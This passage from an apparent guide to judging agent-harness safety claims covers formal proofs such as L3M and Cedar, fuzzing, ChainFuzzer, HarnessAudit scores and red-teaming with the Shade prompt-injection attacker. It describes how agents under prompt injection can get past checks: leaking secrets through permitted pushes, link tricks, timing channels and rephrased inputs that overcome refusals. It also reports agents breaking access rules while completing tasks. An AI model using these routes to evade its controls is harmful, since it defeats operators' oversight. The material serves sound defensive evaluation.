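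Moon and Varshney are therefore right that an operator doesn't need to redo the proof when a new model arrives. But two of the three failures they describe become more likely as models improve, and they advise pairing the verified loop with a sandbox. An operator who upgrades the model should keep the proof and repeat the red-team tests, because tests on a weaker model may have missed gaps that the new one can find.

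## Checking a proof's assumptions against the running harness

A proof about a harness is useful only if its assumptions hold on the machine where the harness runs. To check them, a buyer can list everything in the trusted base and ask what supports each item. The support might be another theorem, a rule that the build enforces, a check at run time, a set of tests, or just somebody's judgement. Amazon's L3M harness is a good one to practise on because its builders, Eisenach and colleagues, publish a list of what each guarantee depends on and what it leaves open.

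### Proofs about the code that runs

Moon and Varshney's PocketFlow theorem is about a state machine, and someone still has to show that it matches the program people use. Eisenach and colleagues narrowed this gap by writing the harness itself in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Their theorems are about checks that the harness performs while it runs.

L3M controls an agent through capability tokens. A human first writes a grant that lists what the agent may do, such as which Git repositories it may push to and which hosts it may contact. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each authority in the grant. Every function that accesses files, the network, Git or another process needs the matching token as an argument. An agent without network access has no network token, so L3M never offers it the tools that need one. Hostile text on a web page cannot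 create a token, even though it can change the model's tool calls.

Lean's kernel is the small program that checks every proof step. The middle column below shows what it has verified for each of the seven main guarantees.

| Guarantee | What the kernel proved | What it did not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | A file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders | Where symbolic links lead, which L3M checks at run time |
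| Tokens match the grant | Startup creates a token only for an authority in the grant | That nobody can forge a token, which the build enforces |
| Authority only narrows | A new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's | Anything about wider grants that a human issues later |
| Budgets are lent | A group of agents cannot spend more than the first agent's budget | The same result beyond a single batch of loans |
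| Self-written tools add no authority | A program that L3M admits directly names only approved components | That Lean's translation of the program and the code beneath it are correct |
| Review cannot be skipped | A tool always goes to review if its effects are irreversible and no token limits them | Anything about sessions where a human has changed the default review setting |
| Undo | L3M can restore a recorded edit to the exact earlier contents | That Git returns the data it stored, which is a named assumption |

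Confinement depends on more than the kernel's proof. The proof covers the text of the path, so it rules out a path that starts in the right folder and then moves up out of it. But a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, can have a harmless name and lead anywhere. A proof about the path's text can't rule this out, because the link's destination is recorded in the filesystem. L3M therefore resolves each path when it opens the file and refuses to follow links.

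Hard links remain a problem because they give an existing file a second name, so there is no redirection to detect. If the agent's folder already contains a hard link to a file outside it, L3M refuses to modify that file, but Eisenach and colleagues treat reading it as out of scope. This gap may matter more than the theorem to an operator worried about secrets, but the operator can easily deal with it by looking for such links before handing over the folder.

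Tokens would be useless if any tool could make its own. The build prevents this with a linter, a program that inspects the code and rejects any that creates a token outside the module that defines it. The linter also rejects code that writes files or starts new processes outside a short list of trusted modules. It reads the code after Lean has expanded it, so giving a forbidden function another name does not hide it. But nobody has proved that the linter catches everything. If it had a gap, a tool could forge a token and Lean would still accept every theorem in the table. The evidence to ask for is a record of attempts to get forbidden code past the linter.

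The undo guarantee is an example of a good way to handle an assumption that nobody can prove. L3M saves a file's old contents in Git before changing it, so restoring the file depends on Git working properly. Eisenach and colleagues state this as an explicit hypothesis in the theorem, together with the observations that would show it to be false, so an operator knows what to watch for. The guarantee also has a time limit, because Git eventually deletes the saved data.

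A short summary of a correct theorem can mislead. Eisenach and colleagues proved that an agent's descendants can have authority outside that agent's stored grant, though the summary "authority only narrows" might suggest otherwise. In their counterexample, a child receives access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant does not list. Their actual theorem allows for these additions.

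### What L3M trusts and what it leaves unproved

L3M's trusted base contains Lean's kernel and compiler, the Linux kernel, six short C files that handle system calls, four standard programs including Git, a fixed list of certificate authorities, and the model provider's interface. It also includes the settings and records that hold the agents' grants. The evidence for trusting these items varies widely. A reviewer can read all six C files, but nobody can read the whole Linux kernel, which was the source of the Copy Fail flaw.

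The human who writes the grant is also part of the trusted base, because L3M enforces the grant without checking whether it is safe. If someone gives one agent access to both a private codebase and every host on the internet, L3M allows this, even though the agent could then send the code anywhere.

Like Moon and Varshney, Eisenach and colleagues do not rely on the model behaving well. They assume that a prompt injection has already succeeded and that the model follows every instruction in the hostile text. The model can then do anything its grant allows, which they acknowledge can include real damage.

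Under the heading "What is not claimed", they add that no theorem shows a whole session is safe. Each theorem covers one check, and the argument that the checks work together is informal. For example, an agent that can read a secret key could copy it into a file and push the file to a repository it is allowed to use. Every step would pass its check, much as every request in the Claude Cowork attack went to an approved domain. The argument for confinement also excludes the unsandboxed shell, which L3M offers only under its widest grant. Tests, but no proof, support the claim that a malicious Lean program cannot affect the computer while L3M loads it.

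L3M therefore gives strong evidence for a claim such as "the file tools cannot name a path outside these folders", but much weaker evidence for "an agent session cannot leak our data".

Eisenach and colleagues do suggest a way to limit leaks. One agent holds the private code and has no network access. A second agent has network access and no private code, and the two communicate only by messages. Let S be the private code, M everything the first agent sends to the second, E everything the second sends to the outside world, and Z the public information. If M always has a fixed length of k bytes, then

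I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another, and H measures how much information a message contains. The first inequality holds because the second agent gets information about the code only through M, and passing information along cannot add to it. The second holds because a message cannot reveal more than it contains, and the third because k bytes are 8k bits.

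The derivation is correct, but L3M does not enforce its conditions. The agents could also communicate through the timing or number of their messages, and L3M does not yet limit the total they send. Even if the conditions held, a small bound could permit serious harm. With k = 200 the limit is 1,600 bits, enough to send six 256-bit encryption keys.

### From a checked derivation to a deployment

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* names the two things a buyer needs. The first is a kernel-checked derivation, in which Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions and hypotheses. The second is a model-to-deployment transfer, which is the argument that those hypotheses hold in a particular system.

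The paper is about agents that look for security holes in websites. Such an agent must be free to attack the client's site and nothing else. In the paper's main example, the agent may send at most 10,000 web requests, all of them GET or HEAD requests to the client's subdomains. It may not access local files, and it may report only to the operator's dashboard.

A monitor admits a proposed effect only if the target is in scope, the type of effect is allowed, no rule forbids it, the budget can cover it, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved destination. The budget test adds the effect's cost to the cost of all effects already admitted and compares the total with the limit. The soundness theorem establishes that every sequence of effects the monitor admits satisfies the contract. The proof is a short induction, since the monitor adds only effects that pass these tests.

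The transfer is harder. Whoever deploys the monitor must make sure of three things, none of which Lean has checked.

- Every real effect must have a correct description in the monitor's terms.
- Every effect must reach the monitor before it happens, and must not happen if the monitor denies it.
- The description must include every disclosure that the operator wants to control.

An operator can easily break the first condition by accident, for example by putting the monitor in the operating system's kernel. An agent would find it hard to bypass the monitor there, but programs normally encrypt web requests before handing them to the kernel, so the monitor can read the destination but cannot distinguish a permitted GET from a forbidden POST. The monitor has to sit in the tool or in a proxy that receives the request before encryption, and someone must then make sure the agent cannot bypass it.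 The Lean proof is the same for either placement, but only the second can enforce the contract.

The paper also shows why "checked in Lean" is an incomplete description of a theorem. One of its results concludes that the kinds of behaviour a monitor can enforce are exactly those with certain features. The theorem assumes that every enforceable behaviour has those features and that every behaviour with those features is enforceable. The conclusion follows immediately from these two hypotheses, so all the difficulty lies in establishing them. The paper acknowledges this and calls the result a schema, but a reader who saw only a list of machine-checked theorems could easily think that Lean had proved the hypotheses.

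### Where verified software has failed

Experience with earlier verified software suggests where to look for false assumptions. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) provide the most detailed evidence in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Over more than eight months, they read the code, ran it under difficult conditions such as duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes, and found 16 bugs.

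| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim (unverified code between the verified program and the network or disk) | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safe, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar client tested a condition that was already certain to be true |
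| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is the best evidence for proof. They searched specifically for such bugs, and protocols for keeping copies consistent are notoriously difficult. In four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs reported over a single year. They caution against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. Even so, the proofs seem to have worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

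The bugs clustered in the few hundred lines of code that connected the verified parts to everything else. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim bugs. In an agent harness, the corresponding places are the parser that reads the model's replies, the wrappers around tools, and the code that opens files and connections. These places should be tested first and most rigorously. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for such places in the systems they studied, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

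One failure occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified program. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory it would need.

The developers confirmed all the problems but did not agree that every one was a bug. When told that IronFleet's specification lacked a rule about repeated requests, for example, its developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included one. Chapar's developers said that their guarantee held if the network behaved as the proof assumed. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but Chapar sent its messages by UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate them, so users could still receive the wrong data.

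Readers on a system safety mailing list also disagreed about what the study meant. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the bug count was misleading without the finding about protocols. Jones (2017) replied under the same title that the proper comparison was with other techniques given the same resources. Jones is right that a buyer with a fixed budget needs this comparison, but the study did not make it.

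Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of this kind. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a verified compiler. The other ten compilers averaged about three times as many, though bug counts also depend on how thoroughly each compiler is tested. Like Fonseca and colleagues, they concluded that verification reduces bugs but does not replace testing.

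McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, wrote a formal specification for the permission logic of an AI workflow system and compared the running system with it on random inputs. The 188th input revealed a bug in the running system that its unit tests had missed.

### Cheaper proofs and smaller trusted bases

The original 2009 proof of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, assumed that the compiler, the handwritten assembly code and the hardware were correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the work at 20 person-years. Both the amount of work required and the assumption about the compiler are now changing.

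A proof about a compiled program, unlike one about source code, does not depend on the compiler to translate the code faithfully. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in many servers and PCs. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The approach works whatever language or compiler produced the program, but it requires an accurate model of the processor, and x86 is particularly hard to model.

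Anthropic and the company Theorem also worked on compiled code, at a much larger scale. They had Claude turn existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into formal statements and prove them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs. Each program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 MB.

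OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. Nobody needs to read the proofs because Rocq checks the steps, but people do need to read the statements and the model of the environment. While proving the libraries safe, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. This is strong evidence that proofs help even developers who already fuzz their code.

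The result would remove an important route of attack on a harness that uses one of these libraries, because a memory error in a file reader can let a malicious document take control of the program. But the proofs are about code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that most laptops and servers do not use, so the copy of the library on a typical machine is a different compiled program. The proofs also cover only what the test programs exercise, and they assume that the models of the processor and Linux are accurate. The theorem excludes files of 64 MB or more, but this is the easiest condition to satisfy, because the harness can refuse such files before passing them to the library. None of these proofs restricts which files an agent may read or where it may send them.

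AI has also made harnesses easier to formalize. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but point out that it doesn't prove the code correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to emphasise work that still needs experts. But the bugs in IronFleet and Chapar support their argument, as does the empty condition in Moon and Varshney's document workflow.

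### Questions to put to a proof

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) observes that people mean many different things by "formally verified". To find out what a vendor means, it is usually enough to ask which code the proof covers, which policy it proves, which assumptions it makes, and who checked them.

The vendor should be able to name the exact code the proof covers and show that the customer will run that code. If the proof is about source code, it relies on the compiler to translate that code correctly. A proof about one compiled program doesn't cover another program compiled from the same source. If the vendor has patched the product since the proof, someone needs to rerun the proof on the patched code.

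To check the policy, the buyer should find out what the theorem's main words mean in the product. In L3M, "review" means that a second model examines the proposed action, and a human decides only if the two models still disagree after a short exchange. When Eisenach and colleagues measured this on shell commands, only 2.4% of the reviewed calls ended in such a disagreement, so "always reviewed" does not mean that a person approves every risky action.

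For each assumption, the vendor should say what supports it, what observation would disprove it, and whether anyone is looking for that observation. L3M's assumption about Git comes with a description of what would disprove it. The assumption of complete mediation deserves the most attention.

Finally, the buyer should ask who checked the proof and who checked the assumptions. Lean or Dafny can check the proof, but the tools around them can still fail. IronFleet's faulty build tool could approve a program containing a plainly false assertion. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving the tools something false and confirming that they reject it. L3M uses a tool called Lean Manifests to work out from each proof what the theorem depends on, so readers don't have to rely on the developers' description. No such tool can establish that the Linux kernel isolates a process or that every connection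 goes through the proxy. The vendor should be able to say who tested these assumptions, on which version, and with what results.

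## Judging fuzzing and differential testing

The assumptions that a proof leaves open need testing, and fuzzing can run a great many tests with little effort. A vendor might report that a harness handled a hundred million generated inputs without a failure. That figure means little until the buyer knows which inputs the fuzzer could produce and which failures it could recognise.

### How a fuzzer works

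*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a week-long fuzzing campaign on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. The campaign used AFL, a fuzzer that works in a loop.

1. It takes a file from a pool of saved inputs and changes it at random points.
2. It runs the library on the changed file.
3. It applies the test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. Here a run fails if it crashes, and a tool called AddressSanitizer makes the library crash whenever it misuses memory.
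4. If the file took a path through the code that no earlier file had taken, AFL adds it to the pool.
5. It starts again.

Saving the files that reach new code makes the search much more efficient than blind guessing, because a file that gets a little way into the library becomes the starting point for files that get further. Fuzzers that use this kind of feedback are called greybox fuzzers. AFL averaged about 1,500 inputs a second over the first twelve hours. By the end of the week, it had run 973 million inputs and found 5,392 paths and no crashes.

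A crash is the easiest failure to recognise. To catch failures that don't crash the program, the tester has to write a rule for what counts as a failure. A property-based test states something that should always be true, such as that saving a document and reopening it gives the same document. In differential testing, any disagreement between two implementations counts as a failure, so nobody has to work out the right answer in advance.

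A clean result is evidence only about the failures the oracle can detect, much as a proof covers only the properties in its specification. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of a privilege-escalation attack, which a fuzzer may trigger without reporting it because its oracle looks only for memory errors.

### Fuzzing an agent harness

A tester can leave the model out and feed generated tool calls straight into the harness's checks. Khan's 12 million operations on an approval gate show the scale possible with a small component. This approach is fast and repeatable, and it covers requests that no current model would make. But it can't show whether a hostile web page would lead a real model through a harmful series of permitted requests. To test that, the tester has to run the whole agent with a live model, which complicates every part of the loop.

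The inputs to an agent harness include natural language. Randomly changing an English request mostly produces spelling mistakes, so the fuzzer needs another language model or a set of templates to write requests that an agent would act on.

The model's output also varies. The same request may lead to a forbidden action on one run and a harmless one on the next, so a single clean run is weak evidence and a failure may be hard to reproduce. Böhme separates two causes of this variation. If the program makes random choices with the same probabilities every time, ordinary statistics can account for it. If something left over from one test changes the next, the tests are not independent and the usual estimates fail. Böhme's remedy is to restore the program and its whole environment to the same state before each test. For an agent, that means a fresh virtual machine, the original files and an empty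 memory.

A violation can occur without a crash. An agent that reads the wrong customer's record will usually finish its task normally, and the test oracle will detect the mistake only if it has a record of what the agent read and a rule about what the agent was allowed to read.

### Cedar: testing production code against a proved model

Cedar is the best-documented case of combining testing with proof. It is a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing rules about who may do what to which resource, and it is separate from the authorization engine that AWS rebuilt in Dafny. An application sends each request to Cedar's authorizer, which allows it only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, so it refuses any request that no rule covers. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report in *Cedar* that AWS uses the language at scale in its own products.

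Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe two versions of Cedar's core. One is a 1,673-line model in Lean, written to be easy to read. They proved several properties of it, including that a forbid rule always takes precedence and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The other is the production code, 15,693 lines of Rust, which includes the optimisations, error messages and parsers that the model leaves out.

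No proof shows that the two versions agree, so the team uses differential testing. A fuzzer generates rules, data and requests, gives them to both versions, and reports any difference in the answers. For parts without a Lean model, such as the parser that reads the rules, the team uses property-based tests. A refinement proof would have covered every input, but in 2024 the tools for verifying Rust could not handle much of its standard library. The team could also have run code generated from the Lean model, but engineers would have found it hard to debug.

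Proof found 4 bugs and testing found 21.

| Method | Part of Cedar | Bugs | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Validator, which checks rules for errors before use | 4 | One made the validator run forever; the other three came up during the proof that accepted rules cause no type errors |
| Differential testing | Authorizer | 6 | Disagreements about the length of a string, the names of functions and the format of internet addresses |
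| Differential testing | Validator | 4 | Valid rules rejected, and disagreements about names and types |
| Property-based testing | Parser and formatter | 8 | Text misread, comments lost, one crash |
| Property-based testing | Validator | 3 | Mistakes in checking names, arguments and types |

Even the ones that may look trivial can matter, because a rule that admits requests only from certain internet addresses is safe only if the software reads addresses correctly. The Rust code, for example, accepted numbers in an old base-8 notation that the model rejected.

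The production code was not always at fault. In one case, the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a string in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it confused users. A disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not which version to fix. Differential testing can thus expose errors in the model as well as in the code, which is useful to anyone worried about faulty specifications.

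Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. Three appeared only on inputs that the generators were very unlikely to produce, including the endless loop that the proof revealed. Three involved malformed rules or schemas, which the generators did not produce systematically. The other three were in functions that nobody had connected to the tests. One bug was in the Rust version of the operator that decides whether a user belongs to a group. A rule that forbids interns from doing something depends on that operator, and a proof about the Lean model could not have found a mistake in the Rust code.

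A fuzzing test that finds no bugs can be weak evidence that the code has none. One test fed the parser random bytes and found no bugs, but the parser did crash on certain malformed rules. The test probably missed these crashes because random bytes almost never look enough like a rule to get far into the parser.

Coverage figures can mislead in the same way. One of the generators reached every line of the code it targeted, but many of its inputs only exercised error handling. In a typical run of another generator, 35.5% of the conditions in the generated rules were just "true" or "false", so they tested very little. The team added a generator that cut this to 9.7%. A buyer should ask to see a sample of the inputs as well as the number of inputs and the share of code they reached.

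The team runs each test for six hours a day on every supported version of Cedar. They say they chose six hours arbitrarily, though by then the tests have usually almost stopped reaching new code.

### Cedar in Amazon's agent products

Cedar now governs agents' tool calls through Policy in AgentCore, a feature of AWS's platform for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the full release to 3 March 2026. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each request and checks it against Cedar rules before the tool runs. The rules are separate from the agent's code, so a security team can edit them without changing the agent.

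The proofs and tests described above are good evidence that Cedar reaches the right decision for a given rule and request, but not of complete mediation. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AgentCore's policy feature intercepts the traffic that passes through AgentCore's gateways, so the customer has to check that the agent cannot reach a tool by another route.

The customer also has to get the rules right. Teams can write them in ordinary English, which the service converts into Cedar. If the conversion is wrong, Cedar will enforce the wrong rule. Cutler and colleagues built a good tool for catching some of these mistakes, an analyser that can prove that two sets of rules allow exactly the same requests or produce a request on which they differ. Someone who rewrites a rule can use it to see whether the rewrite changed anything.

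In June 2026, AWS added filters that check tool inputs and outputs for prompt injection and sensitive data (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). Cedar's proofs do not cover these filters, which have to judge the purpose of a text, so a claim about them needs an error rate.

### Vulnerabilities that need several tools

Cedar's tests check one decision at a time, but an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable. For example, an agent asked for a patch to fix a bug might search the web, download a file written by a stranger, save it and run it as a program.

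In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) built a fuzzer to look for such sequences and ran it on 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. The fuzzer first read the tools' code to find operations that could do serious damage, such as running a command or querying a database, and kept those that a tool's input could influence. It found such operations in 199 tools. It then worked backwards to find other tools that could supply that input, directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model discarded the sequences that made no sense as a task, leaving 2,388.

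Next, ChainFuzzer writes a request meant to make the agent follow each sequence. It checks which tools the agent calls and revises the request where the agent departed from the sequence. It accepts a request only when the agent has followed the whole sequence five times in a row. Most first attempts were unreliable, but 2,213 sequences met this standard after revision. In the last stage, ChainFuzzer introduces test data and applies an oracle suited to the operation. For a network request, the oracle checks whether the test data determined where the request went.

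ChainFuzzer found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. When Wu and colleagues switched off the part that finds sequences, it found only 63. A vendor who has fuzzed each tool separately may therefore have missed most of the vulnerabilities.

The total combines different threats. In 225 cases the test data came from the user, and in 140 it came from outside content such as a web page. The 140 are the relevant cases for a buyer worried about prompt injection. Malicious users are a serious concern for a company that hosts agents for the public, but much less of one on a personal laptop, where the user could run the same command without the agent.

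A vulnerability that ChainFuzzer finds might not lead to harm in a well-configured deployment. For commands, its oracle counts a failure when the test data influences a command that the agent runs, but a good sandbox might make that command harmless. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sandbox permissions and network rules affect what ChainFuzzer can reproduce. The findings are strong evidence that these applications did too little checking between tools, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could achieve against a sandboxed application.

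Requiring five successes in a row makes the reports reproducible, but it also filters out less reliable failures. A sequence that an agent follows in 80% of runs has only about a one-in-three chance of passing. A sequence that works one time in ten would almost never pass, yet an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day could follow it daily.

A model's refusals can hide flaws from a fuzzer. In a sample of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, the original test data triggered the flaw in only 18.2% of attempts, often because the model refused to comply. When ChainFuzzer varied the form of the data, the rate rose to 88.6%. The sample contained only flaws that ChainFuzzer had already triggered, so the higher rate would not apply to agents in general. But a fuzzer that stops at the first refusal is testing the model, and its clean result may be very weak evidence about the harness.

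Live models also make this kind of testing slow. ChainFuzzer made 236,000 tool calls in 68 hours, or about one a second, while AFL ran about 1,500 complete tests a second. A test count that would be low for an image library may therefore be the most that is practical for an agent.

### Violations that leave a correct answer

ChainFuzzer's oracles check the dangerous operation itself, whereas many safety benchmarks check only the agent's final answer or the final state of the system and can miss a violation. Suppose an agent handling a refund opens the wrong customer's file, realises the mistake, opens the right file and issues the correct refund. The reply and the database are both correct, because reading a file does not change the database. Only a log of what the agent read would show the privacy breach.

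In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed HarnessAudit to catch such cases. It has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. The requests are all harmless, but each task includes mistakes that are easy to make, such as opening a similar customer's record. Each task also has rules about which tools and records an agent may use and what it may tell other agents. HarnessAudit logs every tool call, record access and message while the agents work. A program then compares the log with the rules, so the result does not depend on the agents' account of what they did.

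Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest score for completing the tasks, 0.82 out of 1, but scored only 0.43 for following the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, scored 0.56 for completing the tasks and 0.77 for following the rules. Among runs that completed at least 80% of the task, the average score for following the rules ranged from 0.30 to 0.76 across combinations. An oracle that checked only results would probably have passed most of those runs.

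Each serious violation subtracts 0.30 from a category's score and each minor one subtracts 0.15, so four serious violations or seven minor ones reduce the score to zero. A score of 0.43 therefore does not mean that 57% of the actions broke a rule. Even using an unnecessary tool counts as a minor violation. Longer runs have more chances to lose points, which may explain part of the reported conflict between completing tasks and following rules.

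A more important limit for judging a harness is that HarnessAudit's scores do not measure how well a harness enforces a policy it has been given. The agents could not see the rules, and HarnessAudit applied them only after each run had ended, so the scores show how agents behave when nothing stops them from breaking a rule. A harness that enforced the same rules during the run might have blocked many of the violations. HarnessAudit still makes a strong case for checking the whole record of a run.

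A buyer can check a fuzzer's oracle by asking the vendor to switch off one of the harness's rules in a test copy and run the fuzzer again. If the fuzzer still reports no failures, it was not testing that rule.

### What a quiet campaign supports

If a fuzzer with a good oracle finds no bugs, that is some evidence that there are none, although, as Dijkstra remarked, testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme measures this evidence with a method from ecology. An ecologist who has caught thousands of insects in a rainforest wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Böhme treats each generated input as an insect and the behaviour it produces as its species. A behaviour can be a path through the code, a type of crash or anything else that the tester can tell apart.

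The estimate is

Û(n) = f₁ / n

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. If 5 behaviours were each seen exactly once in 1,000,000 inputs, the estimated chance that the next input shows a new one is 5 in 1,000,000. The formula is known as the Good-Turing estimator. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

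We can use the behaviours already seen to estimate how likely the next input is to show a new one. If the million inputs are shuffled, the last one shows something new only if no other input shares its behaviour. That is true of exactly 5 inputs, so the chance that the last one shows something new is 5 in 1,000,000. If every input is generated in the same way, the chance for the next input is almost the same.

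If the campaign has found no failures, any failure would be a new behaviour, so the next input is at most as likely to cause a failure as to show a new behaviour. An estimate of the chance of a new behaviour is therefore a conservative estimate of the chance of a failure, provided the oracle would recognise the failure.

In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had found 447 paths exactly once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had been found exactly once, and the estimate was about 8 in ten million. The estimate was more useful than the time since AFL last found a new path. At 24 hours, that time was only 31 seconds, which might have persuaded the tester that many more paths were close, but the estimate implied a wait of about 15 minutes for the next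 one.

Even a small chance that each input reveals a new behaviour can add up to a large chance over a day. At AFL's speed, 5 in 1,000,000 means a new behaviour roughly every two minutes. The estimate also depends on the number of inputs tested. If a tester saw 5 behaviours once each in 1,000 runs of a live agent, the estimate would be 5 in 1,000, and that risk is far too high for an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day. If every behaviour in a campaign appeared at least twice, the estimate would be exactly zero, but it would still need a margin for error.

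The formula can be wrong in either direction. It is often too high when one input can show many behaviours at once, as when the tester counts each block of code separately. Lee and Böhme (*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, 2025) give the example of a first run that reaches 23 blocks, for which the formula gives 23, an impossible value for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one behaviour seen only once, and divide by the total number of runs. On eight real programs, their method's median error was one-fifth of the formula's. An overestimate is at least safe, though it wastes testing time.

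Greybox fuzzing can cause the more dangerous error, which is to underestimate the risk. The argument about shuffling assumes that the fuzzer generates every input in the same way, but a greybox fuzzer learns from what it has found. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out that its chance of finding a given bug therefore rises over time. An estimate based on the earlier, less effective inputs may be too low, and they propose other estimators to correct for this. The simple formula still performed reasonably well in Böhme's tests of AFL on six programs, so the problem is more a reason to use the formula cautiously than to ignore it.

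### Whose inputs the estimate covers

The estimate is a probability over the inputs the fuzzer generates, but an attacker can choose inputs differently. For example, a harness might skip its checks whenever a command contains one particular eight-letter word. There are about 200 billion possible eight-letter words, so a fuzzer trying them at random at AFL's speed would need more than four years on average to find the right one. The fuzzer's low estimate would be accurate, but anyone who had read the source code could type the word on the first attempt.

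Böhme therefore limits the claim to attackers who have similar or fewer resources and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. The claim does not cover attackers who study the code or adapt their attack to the defence, or flaws that appear only under conditions the fuzzer cannot generate. Böhme gives the example of a phone app flaw that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that never changes the battery level will not find it. Similarly, a fuzzer that varies an agent's commands but never the files in its workspace will not find a mistake in handling symbolic links.

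A tester can learn more about failures in ordinary use by drawing the inputs from that use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Good-Turing idea to agents for this purpose. The tester samples tasks like those users will send, runs the agent on each, and records any new kind of failure. The method then gives an upper bound on the chance that the next task will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen.

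Li and colleagues mainly improve how testers decide when to stop. A tester who checks an ordinary bound every day and stops as soon as it looks low enough will stop too early more often than the stated confidence level implies, because some low readings are luck. Their bound holds at all times simultaneously with a probability the tester chooses, such as 95%, so the tester can check it at any time and stop whenever it is low enough. On a set of real coding-agent sessions, it was also tighter than the standard Good-Turing bounds that Li and colleagues compared it with.

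The bound covers only new kinds of failure. Li and colleagues assume that the developer has fixed the known ones or made plans for them, so a buyer should ask for the rate of known failures separately. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise failures, though an extension lets a cheaper but imperfect judge, such as a language model, do some of the labelling.

The method also assumes that deployment tasks follow a fixed pattern that the tester can sample from or correct for. An attacker can break this assumption by finding the one task in 10,000 that makes the harness fail and sending it every time.

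## Judging red-team results

Red-teaming tests a harness against people or programs that keep searching for an input that works, whereas a fuzzer generates inputs in a pattern the tester has chosen. If the attackers break the harness under the conditions a vendor's claim covers, the claim is false. If they fail, the result shows only that these attackers did not break this version of the product with the time and access they had.

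A vendor's truthful report that its red team found no successful attacks may be very weak evidence that a harness prevents harm, because a stronger attacker might have succeeded. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report it published with the model in May 2026, describes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that hides instructions in material a coding agent will read. As supplied, Shade found no successful attacks on the latest Claude models. Gray Swan and Anthropic then trained a stronger version on a set of earlier models and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded at least once in 23 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 24 against Opus 4.7.

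### The conditions of the test

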